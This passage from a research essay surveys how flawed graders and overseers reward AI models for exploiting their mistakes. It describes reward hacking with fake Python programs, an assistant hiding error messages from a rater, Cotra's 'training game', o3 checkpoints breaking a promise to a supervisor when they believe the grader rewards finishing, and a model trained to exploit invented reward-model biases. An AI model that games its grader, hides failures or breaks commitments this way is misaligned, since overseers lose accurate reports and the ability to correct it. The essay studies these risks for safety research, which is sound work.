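| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random grading mistakes lowered the models' scores by 1 to 14 points, even at error rates that would be unacceptable in a human examiner. A grader that was accurate except when one particular word appeared lowered them far more.

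In the runs with approximate answers, the grader accepted anything close to the right number, and by about step 50 nearly every attempt was getting full reward. Getting the last digits right added no reward, so the models stopped improving. The models in the "Certainly" runs also fell short. They learned to open with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but they never got as good at it as they might have.

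In the "python" case, the models learned not only to insert the word but to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. The grader approved all of it, so a model that wrote fake programs earned full reward, while honest arithmetic earned about 20 percent at the start and never more than 94 percent. The models didn't need any notion of a grader to learn this habit, and they probably had none. The formula for the reward gap still applies, because training reinforces whatever is rewarded, regardless of the reason.

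The effect of the word also depended on how often it fooled the grader. When "python" worked only 80 percent of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, though training took much longer. At 50 percent, they ignored it and learned almost as well as with a correct grader. Expected reward roughly predicts this, since a model that always writes fake programs would win approval a little over half the time, while a model that has learned arithmetic wins it nine times in ten. It doesn't explain why the models ignored the word at the start of training, when fake programs would have won approval about half the time and honest attempts succeeded only one time in five.

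To find what else decides the outcome, Egashira and colleagues rewarded dozens of different three-word phrases, one per training run. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" was common and tended to appear in worse-than-average answers. Once the grader rewarded it, the model ended up repeating the question's instructions over and over and got 2 percent of answers right. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse-than-average answers, but the model used it too rarely to discover the reward, and learned arithmetic normally.

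In another experiment, models did worse with a grader that made strictly fewer mistakes. The researchers had taken the rule that accepted approximate answers and cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the numbers above the truth or only those below it. They think the one-sided range taught models to overshoot or undershoot, whereas a range on both sides leaves them aiming for the middle.

Wrongful rejections, by contrast, did little lasting harm, even when they were systematic. When one grader rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. Such a rule creates a reward gap because a model that knows about it gets more reward, but the model can get that reward and still give the true answer. Wrongful rejections are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of math problems, a rule-based checker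 rejected 10.4 percent of the correct answers and approved no wrong ones. An AI judge on the same set approved 33.6 percent of the wrong answers.

These were small models doing sums, and the researchers had chosen the rules. The researchers saw the same patterns in a 32-billion-parameter model, which is still small by current standards. The survey suggests that unmodified graders can fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against an AI judge that tended to approve answers with a reasoning-style opening, and by the end 94 percent of the model's outputs were little more than the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

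Flawed tests don't always do damage. In one case in the survey, tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the model's training reward by about 8 points, but its accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. The model evidently never learned to write those wrong programs.

Developers can correct for a grader's random errors if they know how often it makes them. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the grader approved 10 percent of wrong answers and rejected 20 percent of right ones. Two methods of adjusting the training for those rates gave results close to those from a perfect grader. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of these corrections failed when the wrong labels were the model's own typical errors, even when it was given the true error rates. An average error rate isn't enough to correct for mistakes concentrated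 in particular kinds of answers.

Some caution about the whole body of work is warranted because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and several central results come from a single run.

### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

The graders in these experiments saw the whole output and misjudged it, but people who rate an AI agent often don't see everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who is competent and fair but has limited evidence. She forms a belief about what probably happened from what she can observe, and rates the agent by the expected value under that belief.

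When the rater assigns a course of events a value different from its true value, the difference is an overestimation error if her value is higher and an underestimation error if it is lower.

Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. The numbers here are invented. A successful installation is worth 10 to the user, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A failed installation is worth −2 with an error message and −4 without one, because without the message the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Installation succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the user can see when it does.

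The assistant can show its errors or hide them. If the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0 to her, or hid a failure, which is worth −4. If she thinks there's a 75 percent chance it did nothing, an empty log is worth 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1 to her.

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2 | 5.2 |
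| Hide errors | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 4.4 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6 |

Training on the overseer's ratings will favor hiding errors by 0.4, though hiding them leaves her 0.8 worse off. She overestimates each hidden failure by 3, valuing it at −1 when it is really worth −4. On average, this raises her rating by 1.2, from the true value of 4.4 to 5.6.

She would be safer if she were more suspicious. If she thought a silent log meant a hidden failure 75 percent of the time, she would value it at −3, and hiding errors would score 4.8, compared with 5.2 for not hiding them. With these numbers, hiding scores higher as long as she thinks a silent log is more likely to be innocent than not. Lang and colleagues point out that if she knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average. In this case, she would know that the assistant always tries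 to install, so a silent log always means a failure. They consider such knowledge unrealistic. The assistant's behavior can also change during training, so that it no longer matches what she has learned to expect.

Underestimation causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, but it leaves only a short log, so she isn't sure it worked and rates it 8. If the assistant filled the screen with pages of progress reports, she would be sure it worked, but the clutter would make the result worth 1 less to her, so she would rate it 9. Training will favor the clutter because it raises her rating from 8 to 9, even though it lowers the result's true value from 10 to 9.

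Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to the rater but isn't, the rater must overestimate it more than the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The result holds at least when what the rater sees depends in a fixed way on what happened. A policy's average rated value exceeds its average true value by the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. A policy that only looks best has a higher rated value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its difference must be larger.

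Deceptive inflation is more worrying because the user ends up believing something false, and it can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The rater's mistakes are systematic, but they look unpredictable to her because she can't tell whether a log is silent because nothing failed or because the assistant hid a failure. The assistant has the information to predict them, since it hid the failures. It can also control how often she sees a silent log, so p, the share of cases where she is wrong, no longer depends only on which questions come up. Whether capable models learn to steer their overseers into such cases depends on the models as well as on their ratings.

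### Why approval rates can't show the gap

In the example of 1,000 questions, the developers see the policy's approvals rise from 900 to 960. Unless they can check the answers independently, they will think the model has improved.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when a model's reward can rise while its true performance falls, for a grader that approves every right answer and some wrong ones. Every approval earns the same reward. If approvals rise from 50 to 60 percent of answers, while the share of wrong answers among them rises from 10 to 30 percent, the model earns more reward but gives right answers 42 percent of the time instead of 45. This happens whenever the larger share of wrong answers among approvals removes more right answers than the higher approval rate adds.

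Their analysis also suggests why the shift can reinforce itself. Wrong answers that the grader approves contribute to the next training step in proportion to how common they already are, so all else being equal, the more of them there are, the harder training pushes toward more. Growth isn't inevitable, though, because whatever makes right answers more likely than rejected ones can also make right answers more likely than approved mistakes.

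A complete record of training, including every question, answer, verdict and internal adjustment, would be identical whether all the approved answers were right or some of them were wrong, because the truth affects the record only through the grader. No monitor that looks only at the record can tell the two cases apart. More verdicts from the same grader don't help, and even a developer who knows that some approved answers are wrong can't be sure which ones. The developer needs a separate source of truth for at least some of the answers, such as an expert's careful audit of a sample.

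The experiments with planted mistakes could measure the damage because arithmetic had a correct grader. Developers most need human or AI judges for tasks without such a grader, where they know neither p nor q.

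## Whether training finds the policy that models the overseer

A reward gap shows that one policy earns more than another, but training never compares the two directly. Gradient descent starts from the pretrained model and makes small changes in whatever direction raised the reward on the latest batch of work. It can stop short of the highest-reward policy if no series of such changes leads there.

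### Cotra's case that honesty loses

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Magma uses reinforcement learning on human ratings and other measures of performance. By the end of training, Alex knows how models like itself are trained and understands the psychology of its raters at least as well as Magma's engineers do. Cotra expects Alex to end up "playing the training game", which means making its work look as good as possible, including on safety, and knowingly going against what Magma wants whenever that earns more reward.

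Besides exploiting raters' false beliefs, which is the most obvious opportunity, Alex could earn higher ratings by seeming kinder or more hardworking than it is. People also reliably overlook some kinds of harm, such as the long-term damage from quick fixes, the risk of rare disasters, and small harms spread over many people. Alex might make Magma's supply chain visibly more efficient from day to day but more fragile in a rare shortage.

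Cotra doesn't think this would be a disaster in the lab, since students and consultants do similar things all the time. But she argues that training doesn't push Alex toward plain honesty. Honesty can at best tie with playing the training game, and only if training never puts Alex in a situation where it could realize that dishonesty would get more reward. If there are even a few such situations, the policy that gets the most reward is to play the game and watch for them.

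The argument so far concerns which policy earns more reward. Cotra argues that training will find that policy because gradient descent is strong. She thinks a procedure strong enough to produce a model that transforms science is unlikely to miss a policy that predictably earns more. "Gradient descent may well be suboptimal in many strange ways", she writes, but probably not in the ways that would suit us best.

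That seems right when the gap is large and appears in every batch of training, but it is much less convincing when the gap appears on only one question in a million. Any procedure with limited data would often miss a gain that small, so missing it wouldn't be a lucky failure of gradient descent.

Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay consider better feedback as a remedy. Suppose Alex talks with people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know better score it for honesty. Telling the flat-earthers what they want to hear would no longer earn Alex a high score. Magma could extend the idea by having Alex talk to third graders while sixth graders score it, then to sixth graders while ninth graders do, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching, and decide to be honest with everyone.

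Cotra expects this to stop some kinds of deception. But a model that understands its training would know that the chain ends with the best-informed people Magma can hire, and it could act as if those people were always the judges. In her example of the medieval Church, the chain would end with the brightest scholars the Church could appoint, and Alex would still do better by hiding what it knew about the sun.

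She gives a similar reply to the proposal to use raters with many different biases, so that only honesty pleases all of them. A model that can't tell whether a conservative or a liberal will score it may well manipulate less, but it can pick up clues about the rater, and flattery works on nearly everyone. Magma could also require Alex to justify its claims. This would help in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle the matter, but in economics or policy, raters can misjudge arguments as well as conclusions.

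All of these remedies would shrink the reward gap, and Cotra's replies show only that none would close it completely. Whether they would be enough depends on how small the gap has to be for training not to find the policy that models the overseer.

### Which policy is simpler

When two policies earn nearly the same reward, training may settle on the simpler one, meaning the one that adds less to what the pretrained model already contains. Some people expect the honest policy to be simpler, because an honest model can state what it believes, while a deceptive one must keep track of both its beliefs and a different story for the overseer. Cotra accepts that this could matter if the rewards were almost equal, though she is far from certain. She expects the rewards to be quite unequal, and points out that people lie when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents must. People may also find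 lying difficult for evolutionary reasons that have no counterpart in a model's training.

In the vault example, the honest policy could be the more complicated one. Christiano and colleagues fear that, in the worst case, the direct translator's conversion into human terms is more complex than the predictor itself. The human simulator needs only a description of how people draw conclusions, and this description doesn't get longer as the predictor becomes more powerful.

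A pretrained language model seems to be in a better position than that on most questions. It learned from human writing, so it probably has a concept of truth close to the one people use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The overseer then only has to draw out what the model already knows. If the overseer makes a few mistakes, the easiest policy for training to reach may be to tell the truth with a few exceptions.

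A rough count of the information needed shows when training would favor modeling the overseer. The count is simple arithmetic, not a result from the literature, and neural networks follow this kind of accounting only loosely. Suppose the overseer mislabels 60 of 1,000 training questions. A model that knows the truth could match every label by memorizing which 60 questions are exceptions, which takes about 320 bits. With a million questions and the same error rate, the list takes about 327,000 bits. A description of how the overseer judges takes the same space however many questions there are. If the mistakes follow a pattern, then with enough data the pattern will take fewer bits to learn than the list. But if there is only one mistake in a billion labels, recording it takes about 30 bits, and training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything about the overseer.

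The pattern might be a few rules rather than a model of the overseer. For example, the biology student could follow the rule "on questions about taste, say what old textbooks say". A model with a few rules like this would collect the whole reward gap without representing anyone's judgment. It would tell the truth wherever the rules didn't apply, even where the overseer could be fooled, so the last step of the argument wouldn't follow.

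A model could patch one or two kinds of mistake this way. If the overseer makes hundreds of kinds, a single representation of how the overseer thinks is a shorter description than a separate patch for each kind, and a pretrained model already has most of that representation.

### How few mistakes would be enough

Even one human mistake in the labels favors the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues accepted that a training method biased toward honesty could still work despite a small share of mistakes. They discuss this margin for error in an appendix to their report. Nobody can say how large it is until such a method exists, which is partly why they worked on the case of perfect labels first.

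The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, they say, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. At an error rate of one in 100,000, 10,000 examples have about a 90 percent chance of containing no mistakes. With a billion examples and an error rate of one in a billion, the chance is about 37 percent.

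The researchers warn against letting the reporter reuse parts of the predictor to learn faster, because this might also make the human simulator easier to learn. They expect that an honest reporter would need a lot of data in the hardest cases.

Besides the AI critic, the researchers suggest more forgiving scoring in their appendix. If developers train the reporter to imitate people's exact answers, every arbitrary choice people make favors the human simulator. The developers could instead generate a second answer to each question and penalize the reporter only if its own answer is unambiguously worse, so an honest answer would almost never be penalized. This doesn't work well for probabilities, since a reporter that gives the diamond a 10 percent chance of staying in the room isn't clearly wrong if the diamond stays. The researchers think a predictor that generates specific outcomes would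 avoid the problem, because the reporter could answer about one definite outcome at a time.

They also suggest tracing which training examples most influence the reporter's answers about scenes where an honest reporter and a human simulator would disagree, then checking or discarding those examples. If a handful of labels determine whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator, those labels should have an unusually strong effect on these answers. This should work for rare slips, but it would probably fail for a misconception that most people share, because thousands of labels would contain the same mistake and none of them would stand out.

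### Whether the model tries the approved wrong answer

The reporter in the vault example learns from the overseer's labels, so it trains directly on every mistake in them. In reinforcement learning, a model gets reward only for answers it produces. If it never gives the wrong answer that the overseer would approve, training cannot strengthen that answer.

Suppose a training run makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 questions, and the overseer reliably approves a wrong answer to 6 percent of the questions. The model then makes 48,000 attempts where the approved wrong answer would be rewarded. If it gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, it will be rewarded for it about five times. If it gives it once in a million, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will never be rewarded for it. Egashira and colleagues saw something like this when a model used one of the planted phrases too rarely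 for training to reinforce it.

Training can only reinforce behavior that the model tries, but how much protection this gives depends on the overseer's mistake. Popular misconceptions are common in the text that models learn from, so a model will sometimes repeat them even before training rewards them. A model is unlikely to come up by chance with a plan that puts a screen in front of a security camera. But a model that can reason about its overseer can work out what the overseer will approve and try it once. If that attempt is rewarded, training strengthens both the answer and the reasoning that led to it.

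Cotra suggests that Alex might tamper with its scores by editing the log of its actions before raters read it, or by producing text that looks like an instruction to the raters to press "thumbs up". She considers this more speculative than playing to raters' biases, because people would find it alarming and might punish Alex for it later. But if Alex gets away with tampering even once, training reinforces whatever inclination prompted the attempt. Punishing Alex afterward might teach it only to avoid tricks that people are likely to uncover.

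### What a strong model learns from a weak teacher

A policy that training reaches early may also be hard to replace. While a model is still clumsy, raters catch most of its tricks, and it might develop a general aversion to tricks that lasts after it can get away with them. Similarly, most adults don't steal even when nobody would notice, perhaps because their parents caught them stealing as children. Cotra doubts that a model would turn out this way. It might pick up some other attitude that happened to go with early success, such as curiosity, and steady reward for deception could wear down an aversion to it. She also thinks the comparison with children fits a pretrained model poorly, since the model may have read many papers about reinforcement learning and could start pursuing reward almost at once.

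Burns and colleagues ran the best-known experiment that bears on the order of learning. They used a small AI model, the teacher, in place of the human overseer. They trained the teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They then measured how much of the gap between the teacher and this ceiling the student recovered. If the teacher gets 70 percent right, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student gets 75 percent, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

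The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but over 40 percent when the teacher was only a little weaker than the student. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does, students recovered only about 10 percent.

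The poor result on preferences is weaker evidence about honesty than it seems, because the correct labels in that task were people's preferences. The students were therefore tested on how well they recovered human judgments, including any mistakes. The result is often taken as a bad sign for training chatbots on human ratings, including by Burns and colleagues.

A student can outperform its teacher and still copy most of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right, and the student agrees with it on 65 of those and on 20 of the 30 it gets wrong. The student gets 75 right while copying two-thirds of the teacher's mistakes. It also agrees with the teacher on 85 questions, more than it gets right. On yes/no questions, the student's agreement with the teacher exceeds its accuracy exactly when it copies more than half the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found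 that agreement was consistently high. It fell below the student's accuracy in only a handful of settings, after they added a training term that rewarded the student for confidently trusting its own answers. Ordinary training therefore probably led most of the students to copy more than half of their teachers' mistakes.

When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before it had seen every training example once. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on preferences and about 15 more on the language tasks. But finding the peak required correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have. The researchers also note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the teacher's labels should lead the student to imitate the teacher perfectly. This looks like the policy of truth with exceptions,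 where the student learns the truth first and the teacher's mistakes later.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging because the argument about overseer mistakes implies that more capable models will model their overseers better. But Burns and colleagues doubt that the result will carry over to human overseers. GPT-4's training gave it no particular reason to learn how a small model goes wrong, whereas it included an enormous amount of human writing. In the researchers' initial experiments on this question, mistakes that were easier to imitate did more harm. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, so the students had no opportunity to discover their teachers' weaknesses by trial and error.

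Another test measured how easily a simple classifier, trained on correct labels, could read the right answers from the student model's internal activity. On average the classifier got 72 percent right on the original model, and 78 percent after the model had trained on the weak teacher's labels. Full training on correct labels reached 82 percent. So training on flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though the model had learned to give some of the teacher's wrong answers. This supports the view that the model already has the concept of truth, but it also means a model can have that concept and still give the answer its overseer would give.

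Later work has tried to explain why students beat their teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that the two models may have learned different things, so a teacher with 70 percent accuracy can raise a student's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes simple mathematical models and shows that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher while relying on its own pretraining for features the teacher can't capture.

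The most useful follow-up for the question of overseer mistakes is Li and Cai (2026), *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They study students that can represent some patterns and not others, and they split the teacher's error into the part that the student can represent and the part it can't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the rest. In the simplest case, they show that

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error the student can represent

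Errors here are average squared differences from the truth. In one example, the teacher's error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the teacher's error.

This suggests that a large mistake can disappear in training while a small one survives. That is a problem when the overseers are human, because a model trained on human writing can presumably represent most of the mistakes people make. The filtering that helped GPT-4 with a small model's odd mistakes may do little about a common misconception. Li and Cai's proofs cover only students whose answers are a linear function of their labels, which excludes ordinary training of a large network.

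They also construct two situations in which the questions, the teachers' labels and the trained students are the same. In one, the student does better than a particular teacher, and in the other it does worse. A developer can tell which situation they are in only if they have some correct labels.

### How much the model must know about its own training

The small models that learned to write fake Python programs needed no notion of a grader, because they kept running into the same mistake. To exploit a mistake it has never been rewarded for, a model has to know something about who is judging and how they think. It doesn't have to know that it is being trained, since a model that treated every question as "what would this person say?" would exploit the same mistakes. Knowing about training helps in other ways, for instance by letting the model tell which episodes count or work out who is at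 the top of a chain of raters.

Cotra expects models to gain this knowledge easily. A model that can do machine learning research has to understand how people train models like itself, and hiding this from it would destroy much of its value. In 2022, she thought existing models lacked the awareness and creativity to play the training game, so she expected experiments on them to reveal little. She compared these to experiments that aliens might run on mice to predict how the crew of an approaching human spaceship will behave. Her objection to such experiments is now much weaker, because OpenAI's newer models do reason about their graders.

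She also said what would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing the color red, and train it with rewards for using that ability, for instance by approaching red objects. They would then predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects, and be right many times over. In her view, anyone who expects honesty to survive when dishonesty earns more reward is claiming to know how gradient descent falls short, and should be able to predict those failures. The large students that copied fewer mistakes than they could have are a partial example, but the result surprised Burns and colleagues, so it doesn't meet her standard.

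### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to the idea that training makes a model want reward at all. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action that earned it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing trash, going to it and putting it away, but it doesn't follow that the robot cares about the reward. Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses large neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake above everything else.

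Turner's argument doesn't remove the reward gap. When the biology teacher approves a wrong answer about the tongue, training still strengthens whatever produced it. But if the student was only repeating a textbook, training strengthens that habit and doesn't teach her to seek approval on every subject. Reward strengthens approval-seeking only if the model reached its answer by thinking about approval. The argument therefore weakens the claim that mistakes produce an overseer-modeling policy from scratch, but it weakens the claim less for models that already reason about who is judging them.

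Critics think Turner's claim covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad. ARC's vault is a clear case because it is designed to search for the plan with the highest predicted rating. Others accept Turner's account of how training works but point out that a language model can know what reward is, reason about how to get it, and act on that reasoning.

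Cotra's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on whether training finds the policy that models the overseer. A model with a different goal, such as discovering all the secrets of the universe, would also have a reason to score well in training, because a high score makes it more likely that future models will share that goal.

Careless feedback can also reward a model for seeming more trustworthy than it is, whether or not the model intends this. Some pretense is therefore likely by default and is weak evidence that a model is hiding a plan to gain power. Flawed feedback can reward openly bad behavior that raters like, so a model that plays to its raters won't always look well behaved in training.

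## Evidence from trained models

If training rewards a model for tracking its overseer, the model's behavior should come to depend on what it believes the overseer approves of. Researchers can test this by changing the belief and watching the behavior. Højmark and colleagues did this in July 2026 with four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's o3. The later checkpoints followed their beliefs about the grader much more closely than the earlier ones, though it is less clear that overseer mistakes caused the change.

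### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader would be to state the new belief in the prompt, but a capable model may doubt the statement or recognize it as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the user against the grader because it thought graders would reward that choice. A model that reasons this way would pass a test for reward-seeking by choosing the behavior it expects to be rewarded.

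Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's belief through further training, using a method called synthetic document finetuning. They had an AI model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in an invented world where the belief was true. They then trained the model on these documents in the same way it had first learned from ordinary text. The documents describe only what someone rewards or prefers, and never show an AI model acting on it, because the trained model might then copy the behavior without caring about the reward.

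The first experiments used Python style choices that have no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a one-line list comprehension or a longer loop, put text in single or double quotes, and write code that either catches errors and continues or stops at the first one.

If the model were taught only that the grader rewards list comprehensions, it might still write more of them for its users' sake, through the belief transfer described earlier. Højmark and colleagues add that reading so much about list comprehensions might bring them to mind. In early experiments, they taught one belief at a time to models they had already trained to please a known party. The style shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the measurement could not identify the party each model was trained to please.

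The experiment uses two copies of the model, which read documents describing a grader and users who want opposite things. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users, so both read about comprehensions and loops equally often. The first copy will write more comprehensions if the model seeks reward, and the second will if it serves its users.

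The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Percentages are awkward here because a model that already uses double quotes 95 percent of the time has little room to use them more. The researchers therefore convert each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. A rise of one unit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which takes a rate of 50 percent to 73 percent, or a rate of 95 percent to 98 percent. A rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent would have infinite log-odds, so the researchers add one imaginary answer of each kind to every count.

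They used documents of this kind about the grader, the worldwide community of people who use AI models to write code, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. The law was a control because they expected a model to have little reason to care about an invented European regulation on quotation marks.

### Models with a known target

The gap is useful only if it reflects which party a model is trying to please. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with one meant to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they put the model in a workspace full of documents in which the three parties wanted different things, and told it to follow one of them. They kept the attempts in which it did, rewrote the model's reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained the model on the result.

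On a set of 100 short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the documents put the grader and users in conflict, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they wrote comprehensions.

On three other sets of coding tasks, the method worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and their other checks showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its target least reliably. Its gaps did move toward users compared with the original. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and the error is in the same direction as their main finding.

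A positive gap for a single model is weak evidence that it is reward-seeking, because the documents about the grader might have been a little more convincing than the rest. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence, since both versions read the same documents.

### The o3 checkpoints

The four checkpoints came from reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones in the three pairings that included the grader, and stayed flat or changed comparatively little in the other three.

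This pattern fits a growing tendency to follow the grader, but later checkpoints might instead have absorbed the documents better and so acted more strongly on a preference they already had. That would widen the gaps involving the grader and leave any gap near zero unchanged. The researchers examined this explanation and several others, including that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more opportunity to recall the documents. They concluded that none accounted for the change.

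The rise was steep on the short Python tasks. It was smaller and less certain on a set of longer programming exercises and a set that mixed coding with moral dilemmas. The researchers don't know why, but the copies may have recalled the documents less often on those two sets.

Another version of the test used honesty, since quotation marks don't matter much. The new documents described situations where some rule blocks a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a certain tool, and it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

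The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it read any of the documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much more. It seems to have already been behaving as though graders care about finished work. The copy that kept its promises did so while believing that OpenAI's leadership would rather see the task done, and its apparent honesty depended on a belief about the grader.

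With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent, regardless of which party favored it. On a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint sometimes described the choice directly in its written reasoning. In one transcript, it wrote that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure but that the grader only runs tests, and then it broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues label the transcripts they print as cherry-picked, so these examples show what such reasoning looks like but not how common it is. The measured rates don't depend on these transcripts.

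These results come from one training run of one family of models. The checkpoints are not public, and most of the tasks were short programming tasks rather than the long projects where a misleading model could do the most harm. Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy. To see how much a rate varies by chance, the researchers trained one setting five times on a smaller model, and the results differed by 4 to 6 points. The five versions shared over 80 percent of their documents, so the real variation is probably larger, though a gap of 78 points is unlikely to be chance.

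Finetuning might also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the original and finetuned models broadly. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or had not learned the belief from the documents. A more capable model might notice that someone had planted the belief.

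### Models trained to fool their tests

The o3 run mixed many kinds of tasks and graders, and outsiders can't tell how many mistakes those graders made. Redwood Research provides a cleaner case. It used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks scored by tests that a model could pass without doing the work. Both learned to pass the tests this way. The tests reliably accepted a recognizable kind of bad work, which is the kind of grader flaw the argument depends on.

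Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents as before. On the short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 after Redwood's training. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 points to 15. The gap also grew for the other two styles, and it generally grew on the other three sets of tasks. The main exception was Kimi on the promise-keeping task, where the measurements were very uncertain.

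The effect may be smaller in Kimi because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership. The difference is also consistent with Redwood's impression, formed before the measurement, that the training had affected the gpt-oss model more strongly.

The documents covered matters such as loops and quotation marks, and never mentioned the flaws these models had learned to exploit. If Redwood's training had only strengthened a few tricks for passing tests, there would be no reason for the models to become more responsive to which quotation marks the grader prefers. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. In models that already have a concept of a grader, that computation seems to include some general tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

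However, the only baseline for each trained model is the original model, before any of Redwood's training. A fairer comparison would add a third model, trained for just as long on the same tasks but with tests that have no exploitable flaws. Without it, the rise could come from the flaws in the tests or from training against any tests.

### Fifty-two invented biases

A 2025 Anthropic experiment shows most clearly how a model can turn particular overseer mistakes into a general policy. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to build a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows users wouldn't want it.

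The researchers began with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a list of 52 invented biases in reward models. According to the list, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place, and to Python variable names in a format that Python programmers normally avoid. They give lower scores to answers that suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers trained Claude on documents that presented these biases as established facts, discovered in a fictional Oxford study.

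At this stage the model could describe the overseer's biases, but this knowledge alone did not lead it to exploit them more often than the original Haiku did.

In the next stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example answers that did so and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had only those 47 biases. The model came to exploit the 47 far more often. It also began to exploit the five held-out biases, which training had never rewarded. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

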